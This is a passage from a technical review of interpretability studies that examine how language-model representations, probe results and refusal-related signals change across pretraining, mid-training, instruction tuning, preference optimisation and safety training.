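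Ashoff and Rodu deliberately produced concept collapse in Llama-3.2-1B by fine-tuning it on sentences that defined every test word as "to go to an aquarium". The more aggressive the fine-tuning, the closer the activations came to being equally far apart. In the finished OLMo 2 1B, which had no such training, the distances between activations became less equal with depth, so later layers had more structure.

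Ashoff and Rodu also examined 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B: 15 from pretraining and five from each of three mid-training runs. During pretraining, the difference from the untrained model followed a general trend but fluctuated between checkpoints. The pattern was clearer in mid-training, where the structures were dissimilar while the learning rate was high and converged as it fell to zero. This held both when they compared the checkpoints with the last one from pretraining and when they compared them with equally distant points. They describe the change as stabilisation and do not claim that mid-training moved OLMo 2 towards or away from collapse.

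We should expect some of this convergence whatever the model learns. When the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the first fifth of the run accounts for 36% of the summed learning rate and the last fifth for 4%. The weights can't move much near the end, so late checkpoints from one run will resemble each other. The mid-training checkpoints are also separated by far fewer tokens than the pretraining checkpoints, since each mid-training run covers about 50 billion tokens and pretraining covers 4 trillion. Agreement between the three runs would be more informative, because they used the data in different orders.

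### Opposite directions in OLMo 3 and Apertus

Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026), in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, measured separation between two groups of exam questions. One group came from subjects that rely on knowledge, such as anatomy, and the other from subjects that rely on reasoning, such as formal logic. At the last token of each question, they computed

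R = ‖m₁ − m₀‖² / (V₁ + V₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the average activations of the two groups and V₁ and V₀ are the variances within them, summed over all directions. For two groups of equal size, the between-category share is R/(R + 2), so R belongs to the third sense of discreteness. The table gives values for the residual stream. R is averaged over layers, and the shares are calculated from those averages.

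| | OLMo 3 7B, first to last checkpoint | Apertus 1.0 8B, first to last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.275 to 0.156 | 0.252 to 0.323 |
| Between-category share | 12% to 7% | 11% to 14% |
| Score of a linear probe (macro-F1) | 0.814 to 0.849 | 0.790 to 0.795 |
| Accuracy on knowledge questions | 0.283 to 0.585 | 0.260 to 0.621 |
| Accuracy on reasoning questions | 0.279 to 0.460 | 0.254 to 0.433 |

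Both models became much better at answering the questions, but the separation between groups fell in OLMo 3 and rose in Apertus, so greater ability evidently does not require greater separation of this kind. In OLMo 3, the probe also improved while R fell. This is possible because a probe can use a few informative directions, while R counts the variance in all directions.

The Apertus checkpoints come only from pretraining, so they don't conflict with the OLMo 3 results on mid-training. Two of OLMo 3's seven checkpoints come from mid-training, at steps 1,000 and 47,684, and R rose between them even though it fell over the whole series. This is one of the few direct measurements of separation within mid-training, but it rests on two checkpoints of a single run. In Apertus, R fell from 0.306 to 0.255 when the data mixture changed late in pretraining, before the learning rate's final decline,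 so R can either rise or fall when the data changes.

The wording of the questions may also account for part of R. In five finished instruct models, a classifier that used only the text told the two groups of questions apart nearly as well as a probe on the activations. The probe's advantage was 0.017 to 0.070 and was not statistically significant in any model. A change in R could therefore mean that the model represents the vocabulary of anatomy or algebra more strongly, with no change in how it represents knowledge and reasoning.

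In these measurements, effective rank and R did not rise and fall together. OLMo 3's effective rank within the groups rose slightly, from 0.700 to 0.716 of its maximum, while R fell. In Apertus it stayed between about 0.64 and 0.67 while R rose. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad therefore treat effective rank as a sign of contraction, but not as evidence of separation by itself. Their values cannot be compared with those of Li and colleagues, because they calculate the fractions pᵢ from standard deviations and Li and colleagues use variances. When two directions hold 90% and 10% of the variance, the first method gives a rank of 1.75 and the second gives 1.38.

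### What probes can read at each stage

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports a larger change during mid-training. It describes probes for truth, each trained on a million labelled examples, at several points in OLMo 3's training.

| Point in training, OLMo 3 7B | Probe error |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, step 10,000 | 0.286 |
| End of pretraining | 0.151 |
| End of mid-training | 0.105 |
| After long-context training (released base model) | 0.111 |

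The error fell by 30% during mid-training, although that stage is far shorter than pretraining. It rose slightly during long-context training. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the error fell from 0.103 at the end of pretraining to 0.072 in the base model. Post-training lowered it further in both model sizes.

This is good evidence that truth becomes easier to read from OLMo 3's activations after pretraining, but weaker evidence that its representation becomes more discrete. A probe can improve without the two groups moving further apart, if they line up better with a flat boundary. The instructions and written-out reasoning in OLMo 3's mid-training data could also have made the difference between right and wrong answers more prominent.

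*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tests whether a probe can recover information that the prompt has given the model. In OLMo 2 7B, the probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after SFT, then levelled off through DPO and RLVR. The base model itself failed to recall the information 194 times in 400, compared with 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. According to the paper, the comparison does not establish which stage formed the representation. A base model has had less training in following instructions, so some of the improvement at SFT could come from better handling of the prompt.

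The same paper follows a version of OLMo 3 7B trained with reinforcement learning on code directly from the base model. Over 2,400 steps, its recall on a version of the task with more to remember fell from 0.590 to 0.510, but the probe's accuracy showed no trend. The model's output can evidently get worse while the information remains available in its activations.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probe directions across the training stages of OLMo 3. The directions after SFT, after DPO and in the final reasoning model were less than 4° apart (cosines of at least 0.998). The base model's direction differed from them by about 44° in the 7B model and 34° in the 32B model. The concept's direction therefore changed between the base model and SFT, then stayed almost fixed. This does not show whether DPO or reinforcement learning changed how activations are distributed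 along that direction, since a gap between activations could open even if the direction stayed fixed.

Rank rose steadily during DPO in Tülu 3.1, while DPO barely changed the probe results in OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. This suggests that rank and concept probes measure different properties, although the Tülu measurements used different models and concepts from the probe studies. Running one of these probes on the Tülu checkpoints would test this directly.

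### Outputs that change little after pretraining

Yahia and colleagues studied social bias in the outputs of OLMo 2 1B and found that it rose most sharply within the first 130,000 steps, about 7% of pretraining. Overall bias then stayed roughly stable through mid-training, SFT, DPO and RLVR, though some types of bias shifted slightly.

*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that models assign to correct and incorrect word forms, such as "I love books" and "I love book". In OLMo 3, the preference for correct forms levelled off after 10 to 100 billion tokens, but the activations for the test words did not settle near their final directions until about 2 trillion tokens. The paper concludes that models learn word forms before meanings. However, it measured word forms by the model's output and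 meanings by similarity to the final checkpoint, and a model can represent a word's meaning before its activations stop drifting.

They sampled checkpoints from OLMo 3's mid-training and long-context training but drew no separate conclusion about either stage. They found that instruction training did not change OLMo 2 7B's preferences between word forms, a finding they call preliminary, and had no significant effect on the activations for the test words. But on a test of finding one word that links three others, the instruct model favoured the correct answer more strongly in most cases.

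A model's representations can change while its outputs stay stable. If a model already assigns a higher probability to "books" than to "book", its activations for singular and plural could move further apart without changing which word is more probable. Measuring outputs therefore cannot rule out a change in discreteness.

### Large changes in mid-training, small ones in reinforcement learning

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) compared mid-training with reinforcement learning under controlled conditions. They mid-trained seven finished base models of 3 to 24 billion parameters, each on about 27 billion tokens that included mathematics, code and science. Mid-training changed more than 90% of the weights, while the reinforcement learning that followed changed about 5%, mostly in the first 200 to 400 steps.

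For three of the models, they compared activations before and after each stage with a similarity measure called CKA. If the rows of X and Y hold the centred activations of two models for the same texts,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. A value of 1 means that the two sets have the same arrangement, apart from rotation and overall size. Reinforcement learning left CKA above 0.998 on all three kinds of text that the researchers used. The effect of mid-training varied from model to model.

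This is evidence that reinforcement learning preserves the broad arrangement of activations, but CKA could miss a new gap between them. Suppose activations vary equally in 200 independent directions and are spread evenly along one that represents a concept. If training moved every activation to one of two points along that direction without changing the variance, the concept would become fully discrete, but CKA would still be 0.9988.

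The high CKA is also consistent with the falling rank in Tülu 3.1. The rank could fall because many minor directions each lose a little variance, which hardly affects CKA. Tülu may also have changed more, since the models and training recipes differ.

### Separating the causes of a mid-training effect

Even a reliable change in discreteness during mid-training could come from the new data, the falling learning rate or the merging of several runs. Developers usually change the data and the learning rate together. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) gives the example of Qwen3, whose reasoning stage increased the share of science, code and synthetic data while the learning rate fell faster.

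The learning rate can affect representations even when the data stays the same. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that models whose learning rate stayed above zero had a higher loss and a lower effective rank in the last layer than models whose rate fell to zero. Lowering the rate therefore seems to spread variance over more directions. That could slightly reduce the between-category share of the variance even if the categories did not move. This would be consistent with the small fall that Abrahao measured across OLMo 2 1B's mid-training.

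Part of the difference between a model before and after mid-training may also be recovery from a high learning rate. Walsh and colleagues tried several rates for OLMo 2 and found that a higher rate made pretraining results worse, but mid-training then improved the model by just enough extra to make up the difference. Two models that start mid-training in different states could therefore change by different amounts and still end in the same state.

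Merging is harder to assess because accounts of the released OLMo 2 1B model conflict. Ashoff and Rodu describe it as an average of the three mid-training runs. Yahia and colleagues report that, according to the developers' repository, it comes from the third run alone, but they found that the released weights differ from that run's last checkpoint. A researcher who compares the released model with the model at the end of pretraining therefore cannot be sure whether merging contributed to the result.

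An experiment could separate all three causes. Starting from the last pretraining checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, researchers would train on either web text or the mid-training mix, and either hold the learning rate constant or lower it to zero. They would run each of the four combinations three times with the data in different orders. If y is a measure of discreteness, averaged over the three runs, then

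effect of data = y(mix, constant) − y(web, constant)

effect of decay = y(web, falling) − y(web, constant)

interaction = [y(mix, falling) − y(mix, constant)] − [y(web, falling) − y(web, constant)]

The interaction shows whether lowering the learning rate has a different effect with the new data than with web text. To measure the effect of merging, the researchers would average the weights of the three runs in each combination and compare the merged model with the separate runs. Merging may have the most effect where the learning rate stayed constant, since averaging weights and lowering the rate both remove some of the random variation that recent batches leave in the weights.

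Part of this design could follow *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model with the OLMo 2 architecture and branched off at several checkpoints. In each branch, the learning rate fell to zero over 5 billion tokens before SFT and reinforcement learning. If the twelve runs also used 5 billion tokens each, they would need 60 billion in total, or 1.5% of the tokens used to pretrain OLMo 2 1B. Researchers could then give the resulting models the same post-training to see whether any differences last.

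The measurements should include the share of activations midway between two values of a concept and the sharpness of the plateau boundaries. They should use the same ordinary text for every model, because otherwise the new data could change both the model and the test. If the middle emptied in every run on the new mix, even at a constant learning rate, the data would be the likely cause. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* notes that such mixes often contain examples in instruction format, so a further set of runs could leave these out. If the middle emptied only when the learning rate fell, on either kind of text, the learning rate would be the cause.

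## Before-and-after comparisons of instruction tuning and preference optimisation

Developers have released many pairs of base and instruct models but few series of post-training checkpoints. Comparing the two models in a pair shows the combined effect of all post-training stages, so it usually cannot separate the effect of SFT from that of later stages. Some researchers therefore train their own SFT and DPO versions of a single base model.

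### The step from 9 to 10

Numbers offer the most direct comparison of a category boundary before and after instruction tuning. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, asked whether models place 9 and 10 farther apart than the sizes of the numbers would suggest, because 10 has an extra digit. He used representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between activations with the distances that a theory predicts. For each whole number from 4 to 20, he averaged the activations from four sentences and computed the distance between every two averages. He then compared these distances with two sets of predictions:

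continuous: d(x, y) = |ln x − ln y|

boundary: d(x, y) = |ln x − ln y| + 1 if exactly one of the numbers is below 10, and |ln x − ln y| otherwise

Each set's score is its rank correlation with the measured distances. The boundary advantage is the boundary score minus the continuous score. Cacioli repeated the test at 100, using numbers from 70 to 130. The table gives his results for the one base model he tested and its instruct version. Every row except the last shows the boundary advantage, averaged over 17 layers.

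| | Llama-3-8B base | Llama-3-8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| At 10 | 0.032 | 0.023 |
| At 100 | 0.305 | 0.319 |
| At 150, where the number of digits does not change | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| At 22°C, between "cold" and "hot" | −0.069 | −0.062 |
| Distance from 9 to 10, relative to other neighbouring numbers | 1.71 | 1.57 |

The extra distance at 10 and 100 existed before instruction tuning. The base and instruction-tuned models differ little, and the difference has opposite signs at the two boundaries. Cacioli concludes that their geometry is comparable, but he reports no equivalence test, which would check whether any difference is smaller than a margin set in advance. With only one pair of models, we also cannot tell whether instruction tuning usually has so little effect.

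A rank correlation could miss a widening gap because it depends only on the order of the distances. In the boundary model, any two numbers on opposite sides of the boundary between 9 and 10 are farther apart than any two on the same side. The smallest distance across the boundary is 1.11 (between 9 and 10), and the largest on one side is 0.81 (between 4 and 9). Once the activations follow that order, moving the two groups farther apart no longer raises the score. The last row of the table does measure the size of the step from 9 to 10, which was 8% smaller in the instruct model.

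This test measures the stretching that Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal predict at category boundaries. It cannot show whether the space between the groups is empty, because it uses only whole numbers.

Llama's tokenizer gives 9 and 10 one token each, so an extra token cannot explain the jump. Cacioli suggests that the change in the number of characters is enough, but the model's input contains tokens, not characters, so it would have to learn the difference from how one-digit and two-digit numbers are used in text.

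Neither model showed extra distance between cold and hot temperatures. Cacioli takes this as evidence that a category of meaning is not enough to produce stretching, though he notes that "hot" has a vague boundary and suggests testing sharper categories such as grammatical number. His temperatures ran from −20 to 100, so some had minus signs or an extra digit, which could hide a weak effect at 22°C. The result for numbers may therefore not extend to categories of meaning, which instruction tuning might affect more.

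Instruction tuning did improve the model's ability to compare numbers. The instruct model correctly identified the larger of two numbers at least 99.9% of the time, while the base model performed at chance once Cacioli had corrected for its preference for one answer position. The boundary in the middle layers probably contributes little to this ability. In the instruct model, pushing activations across it changed the confidence of the answer by 0.62 at layer 5 but by only 0.02 at layer 16.

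### Clearer categories in a model's answers

A larger study seems to point the other way. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, tested 77 open models on 128 everyday things such as "lion" and "banjo". Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two items was more similar to a third. The researchers turned each model's answers into a 30-dimensional map and compared it with a map based on human judgements. Instruct models matched the human map better than base models did (t = 5.11), and instruction tuning remained the strongest predictor of this match after the researchers accounted for size and architecture. In a comparison the researchers describe as qualitative, items of the same category also lay closer together in the instruct models' maps, and different categories lay farther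 apart.

Both findings can hold because the maps come from the models' answers, and Cacioli measured activations. The method that produces the maps assumes that a model chooses y over z, as the item more similar to x, with a probability of roughly

p = d(x, z)² / (d(x, y)² + d(x, z)²)

If the model chooses y 80% of the time, z is twice as far from x as y is on the map. If it chooses y 95% of the time, z is 4.4 times as far. This change requires the log-odds of the answer to rise only from 1.4 to 2.9, which post-training could achieve by changing the output weights alone. A more confident model can therefore have a map with clearer categories even if its activations for "lion" and "banjo" are unchanged.

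Base models may also have given noisier answers because they have less practice answering questions. The researchers added only "Answer:" to the prompt for these models and sampled answers at each model's default settings. FastText, a fixed-vector method like Word2Vec, matched the human map notably well. Word statistics seem to contain much of the information about categories, so a base model could also have that information and still answer inconsistently. Comparing activations for the same 128 words in matched pairs of models would show how much the representation itself changes.

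Studdiford and colleagues also looked at separate post-training stages in the OLMo, Instella and Llama families. SFT and DPO brought the models' answers closer to human judgements, while RLVR had less effect. They caution that few checkpoints were available. Greater confidence or better question-answering could explain this pattern just as well as a change in the categories.

### How far SFT and DPO move the directions for a behaviour

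Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, compared two training methods directly. They trained copies of the base model Llama-3.1-8B to show more or less of two behaviours, repeating text and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated view). They say that training "rewrites" a behaviour if it moves the directions that represent it, and "reweights" it if the model uses the same directions differently.

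For each checkpoint, they fitted a classifier to select a small set of neurons whose activity predicts the behaviour. They then found the main directions in which the activity of those neurons varies. If the columns of U₀ and U₁ are r perpendicular directions before and after training, the overlap is

S = ‖U₀ᵀU₁‖² / r

which is 1 if the directions span the same subspace and 0 if the two subspaces are perpendicular. They also measured how well the behaviour's presence and absence separate:

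G = (m₁ − m₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (m₁ − m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of the two groups and Σ is the covariance within them. Along a single direction, G is the squared distance between the averages divided by the variance within the groups. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the model trained to show more of the behaviour and the second is for the model trained to show less.

| Training | Overlap with the base model | Measured behaviour | Separation G |
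|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, SFT | 0.69, 0.71 | 0.72, 0.37 | 76.5, 63.8 |
| Repetition, DPO | 0.96, 0.92 | 0.40, 0.43 | 67.2, 66.5 |
| Sycophancy, SFT | 0.77, 0.80 | 0.65, 0.33 | 11.0, 17.7 |
| Sycophancy, DPO | 0.94, 0.94 | 0.47, 0.44 | 13.9, 13.9 |

The directions' overlap with those of the base model averaged 0.745 after SFT and 0.939 after DPO. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite a behaviour's geometry, while "reward optimization" mostly reweights it. All their reward-optimisation runs used DPO, so the comparison provides no evidence about reinforcement learning such as RLVR. DPO might be expected to preserve more of the geometry because its loss compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting point. When DPO followed SFT, the overlap with the base model fell further, to between 0.60 and 0.72.

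The training settings could explain much of the difference between SFT and DPO. For repetition, SFT used a learning rate 20 times as high as DPO and ran for 100 or 600 steps, compared with 60 for DPO. Summed over all steps, its learning rate was about 33 or 200 times as large. DPO also had little effect on behaviour. The DPO model trained to repeat more repeated slightly less than the one trained to repeat less, and the two DPO sycophancy models differed by 0.04, compared with 0.32 for SFT. A fairer comparison would continue DPO until it changed behaviour as much as SFT did. However, the amount of training does not explain the whole difference, since the 600-step SFT run on repetition moved the directions no farther than the 100-step run.

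For repetition, the overlap may mostly reflect which neurons the classifier selected. The published distances imply that the subspaces had 23 to 25 dimensions, and the classifier had selected only 26 neurons in the base model. Subspaces that fill nearly all the available dimensions differ mainly when the selected neurons differ. The two DPO overlaps are exactly 24/25 and 23/25, as they would be if one or two of 25 neurons had changed. Refitting the classifier to new examples from the same base model would show how much the selection varies without further training of the model. This concern applies less to the sycophancy result because its subspaces had 29 dimensions and the classifier had selected 92 neurons.

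The separation G is more relevant to discreteness than the overlap because it is closely related to the between-category share. SFT had no consistent effect on G. Training the model to show more of the behaviour gave the higher separation for repetition but the lower separation for sycophancy. Wang and colleagues also measured separation for repetition in ten public pairs of base and instruct models, giving extra weight to directions that different models share. Separation was higher in the instruct model in four pairs and lower in six. The changes ranged from about −21% to +21% and averaged −3%. These results provide no evidence that post-training generally makes models separate repetitive from ordinary text more sharply.

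Wang and colleagues also use the word "occupancy", but they mean the difference between the two groups' average squared distances from the origin. Two groups can differ in this way without a gap between them.

### Directions that a base model has but barely uses

SFT might also change behaviour by letting a model use directions that pretraining has already produced. *From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) tested this with analogies. For seven pairs of base and instruct models, Xu separately averaged the activations for prompts requesting a technical explanation and prompts requesting an analogy. The difference between the two averages gives a direction v, and adding αv to a model's activations should make its explanations more analogical.

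Another language model rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for analogy, fluency and relevance to the question. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

| Family | Base models, best score | Instruct models, best score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | 1.36 to 1.88 | 3.52 to 3.90 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 2.35 | 3.12 |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B) | 2.57 to 3.05 | 3.14 to 3.23 |

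Xu attributes the pattern to the amount of instruction data in each base model's training. Qwen's developers included instruction data in the late part of next-token training, while Gemma's kept it out. Qwen's base and instruct models also had more similar directions, with cosines of 0.94 to 0.97, compared with 0.37 to 0.66 for Gemma's. Instruction data in next-token training may therefore have some of the effects that people usually attribute to SFT. But the three families differ in many other ways, and Xu did not experimentally vary the amount of instruction data.

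Gemma's low scores partly come from the scoring method. Its base models received about 1.2 for relevance in every condition, so even with perfect ratings for analogy and fluency, their overall score could not have exceeded 3/(1/1.2 + 1/5 + 1/5), or about 2.4. Xu also measured how much steering changed the next-token probabilities, which does not require a relevant answer. The largest change at any layer (KL divergence) was 0.094 in Gemma-2-9B's instruct model and no more than 0.018 in its base model. This is better evidence than the scores that instruction tuning strengthened the link between the direction and the output. But the value for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct was only 0.004, which Xu interprets as a sign that the model already uses the direction fully. If that is right, a small change can mean either that a model does not use the direction or that it already uses it fully.

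The evidence that every base model has an analogy direction is also weak, because any two different sets of prompts will have different average activations. It would be stronger if the direction also separated new prompts, including ones that request an analogy with different wording.

Xu's steering experiment comes close to testing how sensitive the output is to changes in the activation. Setting α = 1 moves an activation by the full distance between the two averages, so smaller values could show whether the output changes gradually or abruptly. But Xu tested only two values below 1 (0.5 and 0.75), added the vector at every token, and scored whole answers. Increasing α in smaller steps at a single token and measuring next-token probabilities would show whether instruction tuning sharpens the transition between literal and analogical explanation.

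### Features that seem to exist only after post-training

A crosscoder fitted to a base model and its instruct version can search for new features without a chosen behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, did this at the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Each feature has one direction for each model, and the researchers compared the lengths of the two:

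Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d_instruct‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_instruct‖, ‖d_base‖)]

A value of 1 means only the instruct model has the feature, 0 means only the base model has it, and 0.5 means it is equally strong in both. With the standard penalty on active features, the values formed three distinct groups, near 0, 0.5 and 1. Minder and colleagues found that the training loss had produced this apparently clean division into old, shared and new features.

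The crosscoder's penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one model in two ways. First, it shrinks feature lengths, which also makes features seem to appear later in pretraining than they do. If a feature has length 1 in the instruct model and 0.3 in the base model, and the penalty removes 0.3 from each, the lengths become 0.7 and 0. Δ then rises from 0.85 to 1, and the feature looks entirely new. Second, the penalty adds up the lengths of all directions. One shared feature with length 1 in both models therefore incurs the same penalty as two separate features, each with length 1 in a single model, so the penalty doesn't favour the shared one.

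To detect such cases, the researchers measured how much each feature classed as new helped to rebuild the base model's activations. Most of those from the standard crosscoder helped too much to count as new. The researchers then trained a crosscoder that limits the number of active features instead of penalising their lengths. This favours sharing, because a shared feature takes up only one of the limited places, while two separate features take up two. Most of the features that this crosscoder classed as new did count as new by the same measure.

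Minder and colleagues tested whether the new features affect behaviour by adding them to the base model's activations and running the result through the instruct model's remaining layers. On tokens 2 to 10 of the answer, the half of the features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap to the instruct model's own predictions, and the other half closed 6%. The full dictionary closed 78% of the gap on these tokens and 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference as the dictionary did, so the dictionary misses a large share of what post-training changed.

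Some of the new features respond to false statements by the user, requests for a certain length of answer, or reasons for refusing. Another responds to questions about personal experience, with a strength of 57.1 for "When were you scared?" and 15.7 for "When are people scared?" This feature, which post-training strengthened, is inactive on most text, but it is not purely on or off, because in this example its strength distinguishes a question about the model from one about people in general.

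About 40% of the new features were active mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Replacing the base model's activations with the instruct model's at these tokens alone brought the predictions about as close to the instruct model's as adding the most specific half of the new features did. Most tests of discreteness use only ordinary sentences, so they would miss changes at these tokens.

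Minder and colleagues cannot tell whether post-training created a feature or changed which text an existing feature responds to. A crosscoder computes a single strength for each feature and uses it for both models, so it cannot show that kind of change or a graded feature becoming on/off.

### Stored facts, truth and confidence

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, moved activations between models instead of fitting a dictionary. They first looked for where a model stores facts, using pairs such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". They replaced one activation from the false statement with the matching activation from the true one and measured how far the model's answer moved from "false" to "true". Repeating this for every token and layer gave a map of the positions that affect the answer. On seven sets of statements,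 the maps for Llama-3.1-8B and its SFT and instruct versions had correlations of 0.98 to 0.998. These correlations are high partly because the researchers set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, which left many positions at zero in both maps. Individual positions still differed by up to half the full scale.

Du and colleagues got a more informative result when they moved activations from one model to another. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained models, but activations from the post-trained models often failed in the base model. They conclude that the old representations of facts remain usable and that post-training adds new ones. The later layers of a post-trained model can therefore still use the base model's activations for true and false statements, even if the model now produces different ones.

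The direction that separates true from false statements also stayed similar after post-training, while the direction for refusal changed more. Neither result shows whether activations form tighter groups along either direction after post-training.

Du and colleagues also investigated whether entropy neurons explain the difference in confidence between base and instruct models. These neurons hardly favour any particular token, but make the output more or less certain by changing its scale. Largely the same neurons played this role before and after post-training, so Du and colleagues conclude that they do not explain the difference. However, the overlap alone does not rule out that these neurons became more or less active.

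The source of the added confidence matters for activation plateaus, because greater confidence alone can sharpen the jumps in a model's output probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues found barriers between real activations in Llama 3 8B Instruct, so plateaus exist after instruction tuning, but they did not test the base model. A matched comparison could run the interpolation test on Llama-3.1-8B and the SFT version that Du and colleagues used. If only the probabilities jumped more sharply after SFT, greater confidence would explain the change, but if activations in the later layers also changed more sharply, SFT would have sharpened the boundaries inside the model. Running Gupta and colleagues' sentences with uncertain weekdays through the same two models could then test occupancy, by showing whether fewer activations fall between two days after SFT.

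## Safety training and the separation of harmful from harmless requests

Safety training comes closer than any other training stage to teaching a category. It could create a division between harmful and harmless requests that the base model lacks, widen a division that pretraining produced, or leave that division unchanged and connect it to refusal. One influential 2024 study found new clusters after safety training, while another found the old representations still in place. Later work mostly supports a new connection to refusal, although few of its measurements could detect a wider division.

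### Clusters after safety training

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each input pairs an operation with some text. Whether an input is unsafe depends on the combination, just as "design" is unsafe with "a bomb" but not with "a bicycle". The models first learned the language and how to follow instructions. Safety training then taught them to answer every unsafe input with the same "null" token, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO or unlearning (which lowers the probability of unwanted answers).

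For each input, the researchers averaged activations in the feed-forward block, starting at the last input token, and computed

τ(x) = ‖x − m_unsafe‖ − ‖x − m_safe‖

where the m's are the average activations for unsafe and safe inputs. A positive τ means that x lies closer to the safe average. Safety training moved the average τ of the two groups apart, especially in deep layers, and DPO and unlearning did so more than supervised fine-tuning. Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B gave similar results when the researchers compared them with their chat versions.

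The average τ cannot show whether there is a gap between the groups. If the two groups' averages are 1 apart, their average τ can differ by at most 2, which happens when every point in a group is exactly at that group's average. But points spread evenly from −1 to +1 and split into two groups at zero, with no gap between them, still give a difference of 1.5. The averaging can also extend into the answer, so some of the separation may come from the null tokens.

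Two other measurements are more relevant to discreteness. After safety training, a single direction accounted for about 62% of the variance among unsafe activations, compared with 12% among safe ones. Variance in that direction had grown, so the unsafe group had spread out along one axis instead of shrinking towards a point. The model's output also became less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs and more sensitive to changes in safe ones. Low sensitivity over the unsafe region resembles an activation plateau, and we should expect it when a model learns to give the same answer to everything in that region. Jain and colleagues measured sensitivity at individual inputs, not along paths from safe to unsafe ones, so they did not test for the stretching that Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal predict at the boundary.

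Nothing in the artificial language marked any combination as unsafe before safety training, so the model had to learn the distinction during that training. Web text often discusses what is dangerous or illegal. The experiment therefore shows that safety training can create a division, but a model pretrained on web text may already have one.

### Toxicity before and after DPO

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked whether DPO removes what a model has learned about toxic language. In GPT-2 medium, a linear probe on the last layer distinguished toxic comments from others with 94% accuracy. The researchers then found several feed-forward neurons that write in the probe's direction and promote insults and obscenities. A neuron adds σ(x · k)v to the residual stream, where x is the activation it reads, k determines what activates it, v is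 the direction it writes in, and σ is a non-linear function.

After DPO on about 6,000 pairs of continuations, the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the weights barely changed, and every set of them, including the k and v of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. Many small changes in earlier layers added up to an offset δ in the residual stream. The input to the toxic neurons changed from x · k to (x + δ) · k, which was usually lower, so they activated less. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypassed the toxic representations without removing them.

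If DPO shifted every activation by exactly the same δ, any gap between groups of activations would stay the same, as it does under a shared rotation. The plotted activations shift in a consistent direction, which suggests that DPO made toxic output less likely without making the representation of toxicity much more or less discrete. But Lee and colleagues did not measure how well activations for toxic and non-toxic text separate after DPO.

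The later paper *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) attributes only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity to the toxic neurons, depending on the model. This is consistent with the finding that these neurons survive training.

### What base models already distinguish

The largest comparison of base and safety-trained models covers 18 pairs from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, examined what each attention and feed-forward block adds to the residual stream. They used linear probes to test whether these additions distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. To measure support for refusal, they passed the residual stream h through the output layer, which gives each token a score z, and computed

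RES(h) = log Σ_r exp(z_r) − log Σ_c exp(z_c)

where r runs over words typical of refusals and c over words typical of compliance. A block's contribution is the change in RES when the model adds the block's output. The researchers subtracted the average contribution on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones.

Probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models, and post-training did not systematically improve detection. However, the feed-forward blocks' contribution to refusal rose in all 18 pairs of base and instruct models. Only the instruct models received a chat template in this comparison, so Weng and colleagues repeated it on six pairs with identical text. The contribution rose again in all six, from 1.1 to 6.2 in Llama-3.1-8B but only from 3.7 to 4.7 in Gemma-2-9B. In the first comparison, refusal also moved into the last quarter of the layers. With identical text,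 this happened in only two of the six pairs, so the shift probably depends on the template.

An intervention linked the two signals. In Gemma-4-12B, the researchers copied in attention outputs from harmful prompts while the model processed harmless ones, and refusals rose from 14 to 58 in 100. When they also restored the original feed-forward outputs in selected later layers, refusals fell to 16. In Qwen3.5-9B, copying the attention outputs left refusals at 29, so this route does not explain refusal equally well in every model.

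These results suggest that post-training mainly connects an existing distinction to refusal. They cannot rule out that it also widens the distinction, because Weng and colleagues scored their probes by AUROC, which, like accuracy, levels off as the two groups move further apart. If both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and their means are d standard deviations apart, then AUROC = Φ(d/√2).

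| Distance between averages | AUROC | Activations in the middle fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 0.998 | 4.7% |
| 8 standard deviations | 1.000 | 0.07% |

Safety training could therefore nearly empty the middle without a visible change in the probe's score.

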